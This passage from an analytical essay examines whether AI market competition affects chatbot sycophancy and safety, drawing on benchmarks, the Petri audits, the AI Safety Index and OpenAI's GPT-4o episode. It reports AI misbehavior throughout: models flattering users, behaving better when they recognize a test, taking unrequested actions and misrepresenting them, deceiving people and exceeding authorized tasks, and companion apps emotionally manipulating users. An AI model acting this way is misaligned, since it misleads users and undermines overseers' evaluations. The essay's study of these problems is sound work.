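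A ranking of developers also depends on what the test measures. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. The first, SycEval, tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes its factual answer. The second, ELEPHANT, tests whether a model responds to requests for personal advice by validating the user, softening criticism or accepting the user's version of events. Both results could be right, since a model that gives way on arithmetic may still tell people that they treated a friend badly.

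Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophancy, especially softened feedback and a comforting tone. Of the 70 papers in the review, 44 studied whether models openly accept a user's factual mistakes, and only one studied whether they quietly lower their standards for a user. A model could therefore do well on the most common kind of test and still flatter users.

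### The app and the API

Most researchers test models through the API, but most of the public uses the app, where the provider may add its own instructions, filters and memory.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved through the API and in ChatGPT. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. The difference for GPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite direction. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behavior had completely reversed.

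Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, made the same comparison for four providers, using 57,000 replies to posts about quarrels. They used four measures from ELEPHANT. For one, they gave the model each side of a quarrel separately and checked whether it told both people they were not at fault. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

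| | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

DeepSeek, the smallest of the four by web visits, appears to be the most sycophantic in the API results. In the apps, ChatGPT is the most sycophantic by a wide margin, and DeepSeek does slightly better than Claude. DeepSeek's improvement comes from the two-sided test, where its model told both people they were blameless in 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43.0% in the app.

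Klem and Peters could not identify which features of the apps cause the differences. Their results cover one kind of question at one point in time, and some of what they count as sycophancy may be ordinary kindness. Still, three of the four providers' own apps were more sycophantic than the models those companies supply to other firms. A small company that builds an app on one of these models may therefore start with less flattery than the developer's own app has, although it can add more.

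*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) partly supports the idea that small developers' models are worse. It scores how strongly a user's phrasing sways a model's judgment, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. On Reddit quarrels, Mistral's model averages 0.52 across twelve kinds of phrasing, Meta's Llama 0.40 and Google's Gemma 0.33, while three Claude models average between 0.13 and 0.18.

Mistral is the smallest of these companies and has the worst score. But Meta and Google are much larger than Anthropic, and their models' scores are more than twice the Claude average. Llama, Gemma and many of Mistral's models are open-weight, which may matter more here than the size of the company. Google's score is also weak evidence of what Gemini users get, because Gemma is a separate family of models.

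### Automated audits

Petri, the automated auditor that Rinehart praises, tests for other faults besides flattery. Anthropic first used it in October 2025 to test 14 models in 111 scenarios, scoring them for misaligned behavior in general and separately for faults such as deception and sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had some of the lowest scores for misaligned behavior, at about 0.15. The highest scores, between 0.42 and 0.44, went to two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot.

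The worst group included models from the two largest chatbot providers, and OpenAI had models at both ends of the ranking. On sycophancy, Anthropic did too. Its older Claude Opus 3 was among the worst models, scoring about 0.037, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best, scoring about 0.007. Such large differences within a company make its size a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes a larger audit with 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely helping with misuse or deceiving users. xAI's Grok 4 took actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them more often than any other model in the audit.

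Anthropic built and ran this test, and its own models did well on it. To reduce the risk of favoritism, it had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score each conversation, and it has since handed Petri over to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. Anthropic hopes the handover will make the results more credible to other companies. But someone still has to choose the scenarios, and a company may tend to choose problems it has already worked on.

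Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic for the January version, which roughly halved how often Claude models showed signs of recognizing the test. Some awareness remained, particularly in recent Claude models, so their scores may somewhat overstate how well they behave.

Anthropic's reports on its newer models are open to similar doubts. The company says Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that the company's safety documentation understates how serious some regressions are. Simula found similar limitations in reports from OpenAI and Google.

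Outside testers have also found large differences among leading developers. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up under attack, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Google could easily afford strong safeguards, so Gemini's result counts against the idea that rich companies reliably invest in them.

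### Open-weight models

The evidence that open-weight models behave worse is stronger for safety than for flattery. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. DeepSeek's model was also much more likely than the American models to comply with openly harmful requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

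The evaluators work for a government that regards China as a rival, so it is worth looking for confirmation elsewhere. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Leading models differed widely in how they behaved as autonomous agents, and open-weight models did worst.

These tests cover models as their developers released them. Altered versions may behave worse, or better if a company adds its own safeguards.

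However, not all developers of open-weight models are small. Alibaba and Meta have both published open-weight models, and both are giant companies with many other businesses. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller, but they also work under different laws from American developers and have had less access to advanced chips. A difference in behavior between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's could therefore come from size, law or access to chips.

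### How companies manage safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, grades companies rather than models. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and the harms their products already cause. The experts used public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey.

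Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, scoring 2.66 out of 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and Mistral came last.

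The index only partly supports the view that large providers are safer. Its top three companies also have the three most visited chatbots in Momentic's figures, but the ranking does not follow size. Anthropic beat Google, and Z.ai ranked near Alibaba, a much larger company. Lack of money can hardly explain the failing grade of xAI, where the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

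The index also rewards work that is easier for large companies, whose lawyers and policy staff can publish a detailed safety plan, answer a long survey and set up a channel for whistleblowers. DeepSeek and Mistral lost credit partly because they had published no full safety plan. That is a failing in companies that train powerful models, but it does not show how their chatbots respond to a user in crisis. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

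### Companion apps

Companion apps are the most fragmented part of the market. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines one way they retain users. Simulated users said goodbye in 1,200 chats across six apps, and the researchers checked whether the app tried to keep them from leaving, for example by acting hurt, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye.

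Five of the apps did this in 37% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, never did it. Small companion apps therefore differ greatly, and an app's purpose seems to matter.

In experiments with American adults, manipulative goodbyes made people continue the conversation up to 14 times as much as neutral ones. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment. Some tactics, especially needy or coercive ones, also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A provider that judges its product by minutes of use could mistake such a tactic for a success while losing customers. A small app that needs to show investors quick growth may be especially prone to that mistake.

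The audit is the clearest evidence of bad behavior by small providers, but it does not show that they behave worse than large ones, because it covered no general-purpose assistants. A fairer comparison would be between a small app's characters and a large company's, such as the invented characters people can chat with in Meta's apps. New laws on companion chatbots may also have changed the apps since the audit.

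### Size, purpose and market structure

The following table shows which models or companies did best and worst in the comparisons that report results by developer.

| What the test measured | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy about quarrels, in apps | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| Sycophancy about quarrels, through the API | Claude | DeepSeek |
| Being swayed by the user's phrasing | Claude | Mistral |
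| Misaligned behavior in the 2025 audit | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o, Kimi K2 |
| Resistance to attacks on safeguards | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Company safety practices | Anthropic | Mistral |

Smaller developers never have the best result unless Anthropic counts as one. On safety, a few well-funded American developers seem to be ahead of Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The evidence on flattery is too mixed to support a similar conclusion, and the market leader did worst in the test closest to what ordinary users see.

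The answer depends heavily on whether Anthropic counts as a small provider. Claude had only 2.3% of web visits in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two best models in the Petri audit, so by web traffic a small provider did very well. But Anthropic had already raised billions of dollars from investors and had a large business selling its models to companies, which made it very different from the maker of a companion app.

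Anthropic's growth also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Most of the growth in its share of web visits came after its good results. If customers chose Claude partly because they found it reliable, good behavior helped the company grow, rather than the reverse. Claude's skill at writing code could also explain much of the growth.

Small apps are also hard to compare with large developers because many of the apps run on those developers' models. An experiment could separate the app maker's influence from the developer's by sending the same messages to the app and to the underlying model, as Klem and Peters did for the large providers' own apps.

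Even a clean comparison by size would not reveal the effect of competition, because every company in these tests faced the same market at the same time. If small developers' models turned out to be more sycophantic because their training was less skilled, that would not mean breaking up OpenAI would make its models more sycophantic, since its engineers would be as skilled as before. If fear of losing customers made every provider's models flatter users more, large and small providers' models might do so equally, and the comparison would miss the increase.

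Shifts in market share can also change how much sycophancy users encounter, even if no provider changes its behavior. Klem and Peters measured rates of sycophancy in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. Weighted by Momentic's shares of web visits, those rates average 79% using the shares from May 2025 and 73% using those from October 2026. The average is lower in 2026 because a larger share of the traffic goes to the two less sycophantic apps. It would have risen if that traffic had gone to an app more sycophantic than ChatGPT.

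## How leading providers behaved as their rivals gained

OpenAI's record since early 2025 helps show what a leader does when it starts to lose ground, because its lead shrank so much. A comparison of companies at one moment cannot show this. But OpenAI is only one company, and lawsuits, new laws and better training methods also affected its behavior in that period.

The table sets some of OpenAI's decisions beside Momentic's estimates of ChatGPT's share of web visits.

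| Date of estimate | ChatGPT's share | What OpenAI did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 79.0% | Withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | Set a goal of 5% more daily users |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | Put other projects on hold to improve ChatGPT |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | Had recently made ChatGPT refuse and lecture less |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | Had just shelved a model that did badly in alignment tests |

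### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025, OpenAI judged ChatGPT partly by how many people returned daily or weekly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how this measure affected an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

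Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also had a team that checked the chatbot's tone by talking to it. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and too extravagant in its praise. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25.

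OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told the Times that the tone team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI let the favorable A/B test outweigh the testers' doubts. Its release process had no sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

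OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery. One was a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), traces the problem to 2024. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. Early versions that relied heavily on this training hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people loved them on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and the number of daily ChatGPT users rose sharply. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' votes could make the model unsafe.

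OpenAI's dominance clearly did not prevent flattery. The A/B test measured how often existing users came back, which even a monopolist would want to increase. But even while it was dominant, OpenAI paid close attention to LM Arena, which ranks its models against those of its rivals.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly, as a company with a large reputation at stake should. Users posted examples of absurd praise within hours. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, April 28.

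But the reversal was only partial. OpenAI went back to its March version, one of the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called too sycophantic. An older version would have been less flattering but worse at math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. Public embarrassment led OpenAI to remove the most blatant flattery, but a milder kind remained, much as the simulations by Chandra and colleagues would suggest.

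### GPT-5 and the Code Orange

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was much less flattering. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that the share of sycophantic answers in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Stanford psychiatrists working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

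OpenAI made this improvement while it still had more than 70% of web traffic, which fits the view that a company with a secure lead can risk an unpopular change. But it had also faced months of bad publicity, so its lead may not have been the main reason.

Complaints about GPT-5's colder tone also led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for subscribers. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a similar reaction outside ChatGPT, in a study where some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed. A provider that has already made its chatbot flattering may therefore find it hard to stop.

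Google then began to catch up. Its image generator, Nano Banana, came out in August and briefly put the Gemini app ahead of ChatGPT at the top of the app store. In October Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange," an internal alert, and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he added that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange about sycophancy that spring, according to Low's repost.

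This is the most direct evidence that rivalry increases the pressure for engagement, because the head of the product linked the two himself. It relies on the accounts of four employees with access to the company's messages.

OpenAI's actions that autumn were more mixed. In October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again and adults could soon have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after staff grew worried about people who depended on Replika. But also that October, OpenAI reported that changes to GPT-5 had cut the share of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%.

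In November the company made its default model warmer, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) attributes to user feedback. Users could also choose a style, such as "Friendly" or "Candid." One of OpenAI's own examples of the new warmth comes close to sycophancy. In it, a user who has spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people probably didn't. GPT-5.1 assured the user that nobody did and added that colleagues probably respected them for carrying on, though it had no evidence of what the colleagues thought.

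### The code red memo

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI postponed other work, including advertising. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) adds that OpenAI planned to keep this up for eight weeks.

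The memo also appears to have asked for more attention to users' ratings. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote Altman calling for "better use of user signals." This is a reprint of the same Journal article in the Indian newspaper Mint, so it does not independently confirm the quotation. In the fuller text that Low reposted, Altman gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be.

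The Journal quotes the memo's mention of user signals directly, and the reply it printed from OpenAI did not dispute the wording, so the quotation is probably genuine. However, other early reports do not mention user signals, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) states that Altman did not specify exactly which fixes to prioritize.

What Altman meant by "better use" is less certain. The Journal's reporters took it as a call to rely more on the kind of training that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it could also mean filtering out votes for flattery. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Altman also wanted more personalization, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found can increase inappropriate agreement.

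Some evidence also suggests haste. According to the Journal, OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, which may or may not have included making it safer. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red.

Gemini had gained ground on OpenAI through popular images, a stronger model and its place inside Google products with more than a billion users each. A more flattering chatbot would have done little to counter most of these advantages. OpenAI responded in December with a new model and a new image generator. Much of this rivalry was therefore over quality that users could see.

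### ChatGPT's personality in 2026

If rivalry were steadily making ChatGPT more flattering, the changes of 2026 should all point the same way. They do not.

In February, with its market share still falling, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite further protests from users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the protests partly to the successor's comparatively cold personality. OpenAI was therefore not determined to keep every user who enjoyed flattery, but it risked little, because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. TechRadar reports that OpenAI also believed its newer models had dealt with most of the complaints.

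Users next complained that ChatGPT comforted them too much. GPT-5.2 often told people to take a breath or that they were "not broken," and some canceled their subscriptions over its condescending tone, according to Data Phoenix. In March OpenAI responded with a model that did this less, described in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026).

OpenAI illustrates the new tone with an answer to someone who can't find love in San Francisco. The answer drops the phrase about not being broken but still flatters the user, though less obviously, by saying that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and that "You might not be the problem."

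GPT-5.3 also refused fewer requests, which matters more for safety. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone wants trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 offered to teach the physics but would not help with hitting a real target at long range, while GPT-5.3 asked for the bow's draw weight and the distance. Few people would worry about archery, and OpenAI describes the refusals it removed as unnecessary. Still, OpenAI loosened a safeguard because ordinary users complained, and such complaints don't include those of people the change might later harm.

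In May the default model became more concise and asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). This moved away from one of HH's faults, its tendency to keep people talking. The updated model also drew more on users' past chats, files and email. It could still agree too readily. In OpenAI's own demonstration, a user asks whether some algebra looks right, and GPT-5.5 approves the wrong solution before it checks the numbers and finds the mistake.

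By September some users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but five informal tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* gave a different impression. GPT-6's selling point in October was presentation, judging by Wheatley's *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026).

These changes look more like a company's search for the level of warmth its users like best than an increase in flattery each time rivals gained. They also fit the flat trend in sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann found across many companies' models.

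The pressure may still have had an effect despite that trend. Conlon and Schwardmann's test covers advice on everyday decisions, so ChatGPT could have become more flattering about personal matters without changing the results. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 predate the Code Orange. Other factors also discouraged flattery. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o episode, and by the end of 2025 it faced several wrongful-death suits and a warning from 42 attorneys general. Without these factors, the October target might have produced a more flattering chatbot.

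### Users who left on principle

The reputation argument is stronger if customers will also leave a provider over harm to other people. In the best-known case, in late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced an agreement with the department, which it said had similar limits. Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

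Claude's share of web visits rose from 3.3% in February, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, to 8.2% in April, by Momentic's count. The dispute explains only some of this growth, because Anthropic had also just promised to keep ads out of Claude and programmers were adopting it for its coding ability. ChatGPT's monthly visits barely changed over the year.

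Even so, the episode suggests that some people will switch over an issue that doesn't affect the answers they get. But it was unusually easy to follow, with two named companies, a clear refusal and front-page coverage. When a company quietly cuts its testing budget, its customers have nothing comparable to react to. Customers also leave for the opposite reason, as the anger over GPT-4o's retirement showed.

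### Delayed and shelved models

Google's experience supports the idea that competition leads companies to rush releases. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, has said that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT first, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months after that date, because the chatbot still had many problems. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a code red and released products that embarrassed it, including search summaries that recommended eating glue. Haste was not the only cause of these embarrassments. Kahn and colleagues explain that Google's image generator produced Black Nazis because the company had tried too clumsily to prevent offensive pictures.

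In 2026, however, several leaders slowed down despite fiercer competition. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorized.

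In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Google limited its new Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer systems against attack, according to *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (Newton, 2026). It did so after a series of delays, which may have had technical causes, and at a time when many people thought it was falling behind.

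These decisions count against the claim that competition always forces companies to rush. They fit better with the model by Choi and colleagues, in which firms race when the risk is moderate and wait when it is high. If the companies came to see their AI systems as more dangerous during 2026, they could have become more cautious even as rivalry grew.

The companies also gave up less through these decisions than it might seem. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold back the earlier model, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product for business customers. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that its training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

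### Whether the leaders could agree to slow down

Amodei wants rules that bind everyone because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. His November proposals for frontier developers include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, in September, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

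Economists generally expect a small group to find such an agreement easier to keep. Suppose N equal firms agree to test for longer and share the industry's profit equally while the agreement lasts. A firm that breaks it takes all the profit for one period, and after that nobody earns anything. Each firm then does best by keeping its word if

1/(N(1 − d)) ≥ 1

where d is again the value today of a dollar earned one period later. If d is 0.9, the agreement can hold with up to ten firms. If the others take two periods to notice a breach, the limit falls to five. Detection matters a great deal here, because outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training.

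A developer that broke an agreement would in practice win less than the whole market, so the exact limits mean little. But twenty frontier developers would have more trouble keeping an agreement than three would, and even three would need some assurance about the developers they left out. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for example, would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements to raise prices, which is one reason courts are suspicious of deals between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected this defense and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption. Courts could reject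 a private agreement among AI companies to delay their models on the same grounds.

Companies have more freedom to share safety research or develop common tests, especially if each still decides for itself when to release a model. Any company can delay its own model without consulting the others. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, even regulation that would restrict competition, so asking Congress for binding rules is much safer legally than a private deal.

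It can also be a way to shut out rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the industry would shape regulation to suit itself. An earlier example is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), in which makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down approval of plastic pipe. Cooperation can also make products worse, as it did when German carmakers agreed to limit the size of their exhaust-cleaning tanks.

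Whether Amodei's plan would protect the leaders depends on its details. A $10 million risk assessment would cost a company with 500 million users 2 cents per user, and a company with a million users $10 per user. But most small providers run apps on other companies' models, so rules for frontier developers would largely not apply to them. The waiting period could help challengers, since it would hold back whichever company had the strongest model.

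A rule can still be good if the leaders would profit from it. In the example of a race between two firms, both earned more if they waited, and society was better off too. Sacks's objection is stronger against the power to block training. If a government blocked challengers from training models while the leaders kept selling equally capable ones they had already trained, it would protect the leaders' market without removing the danger.
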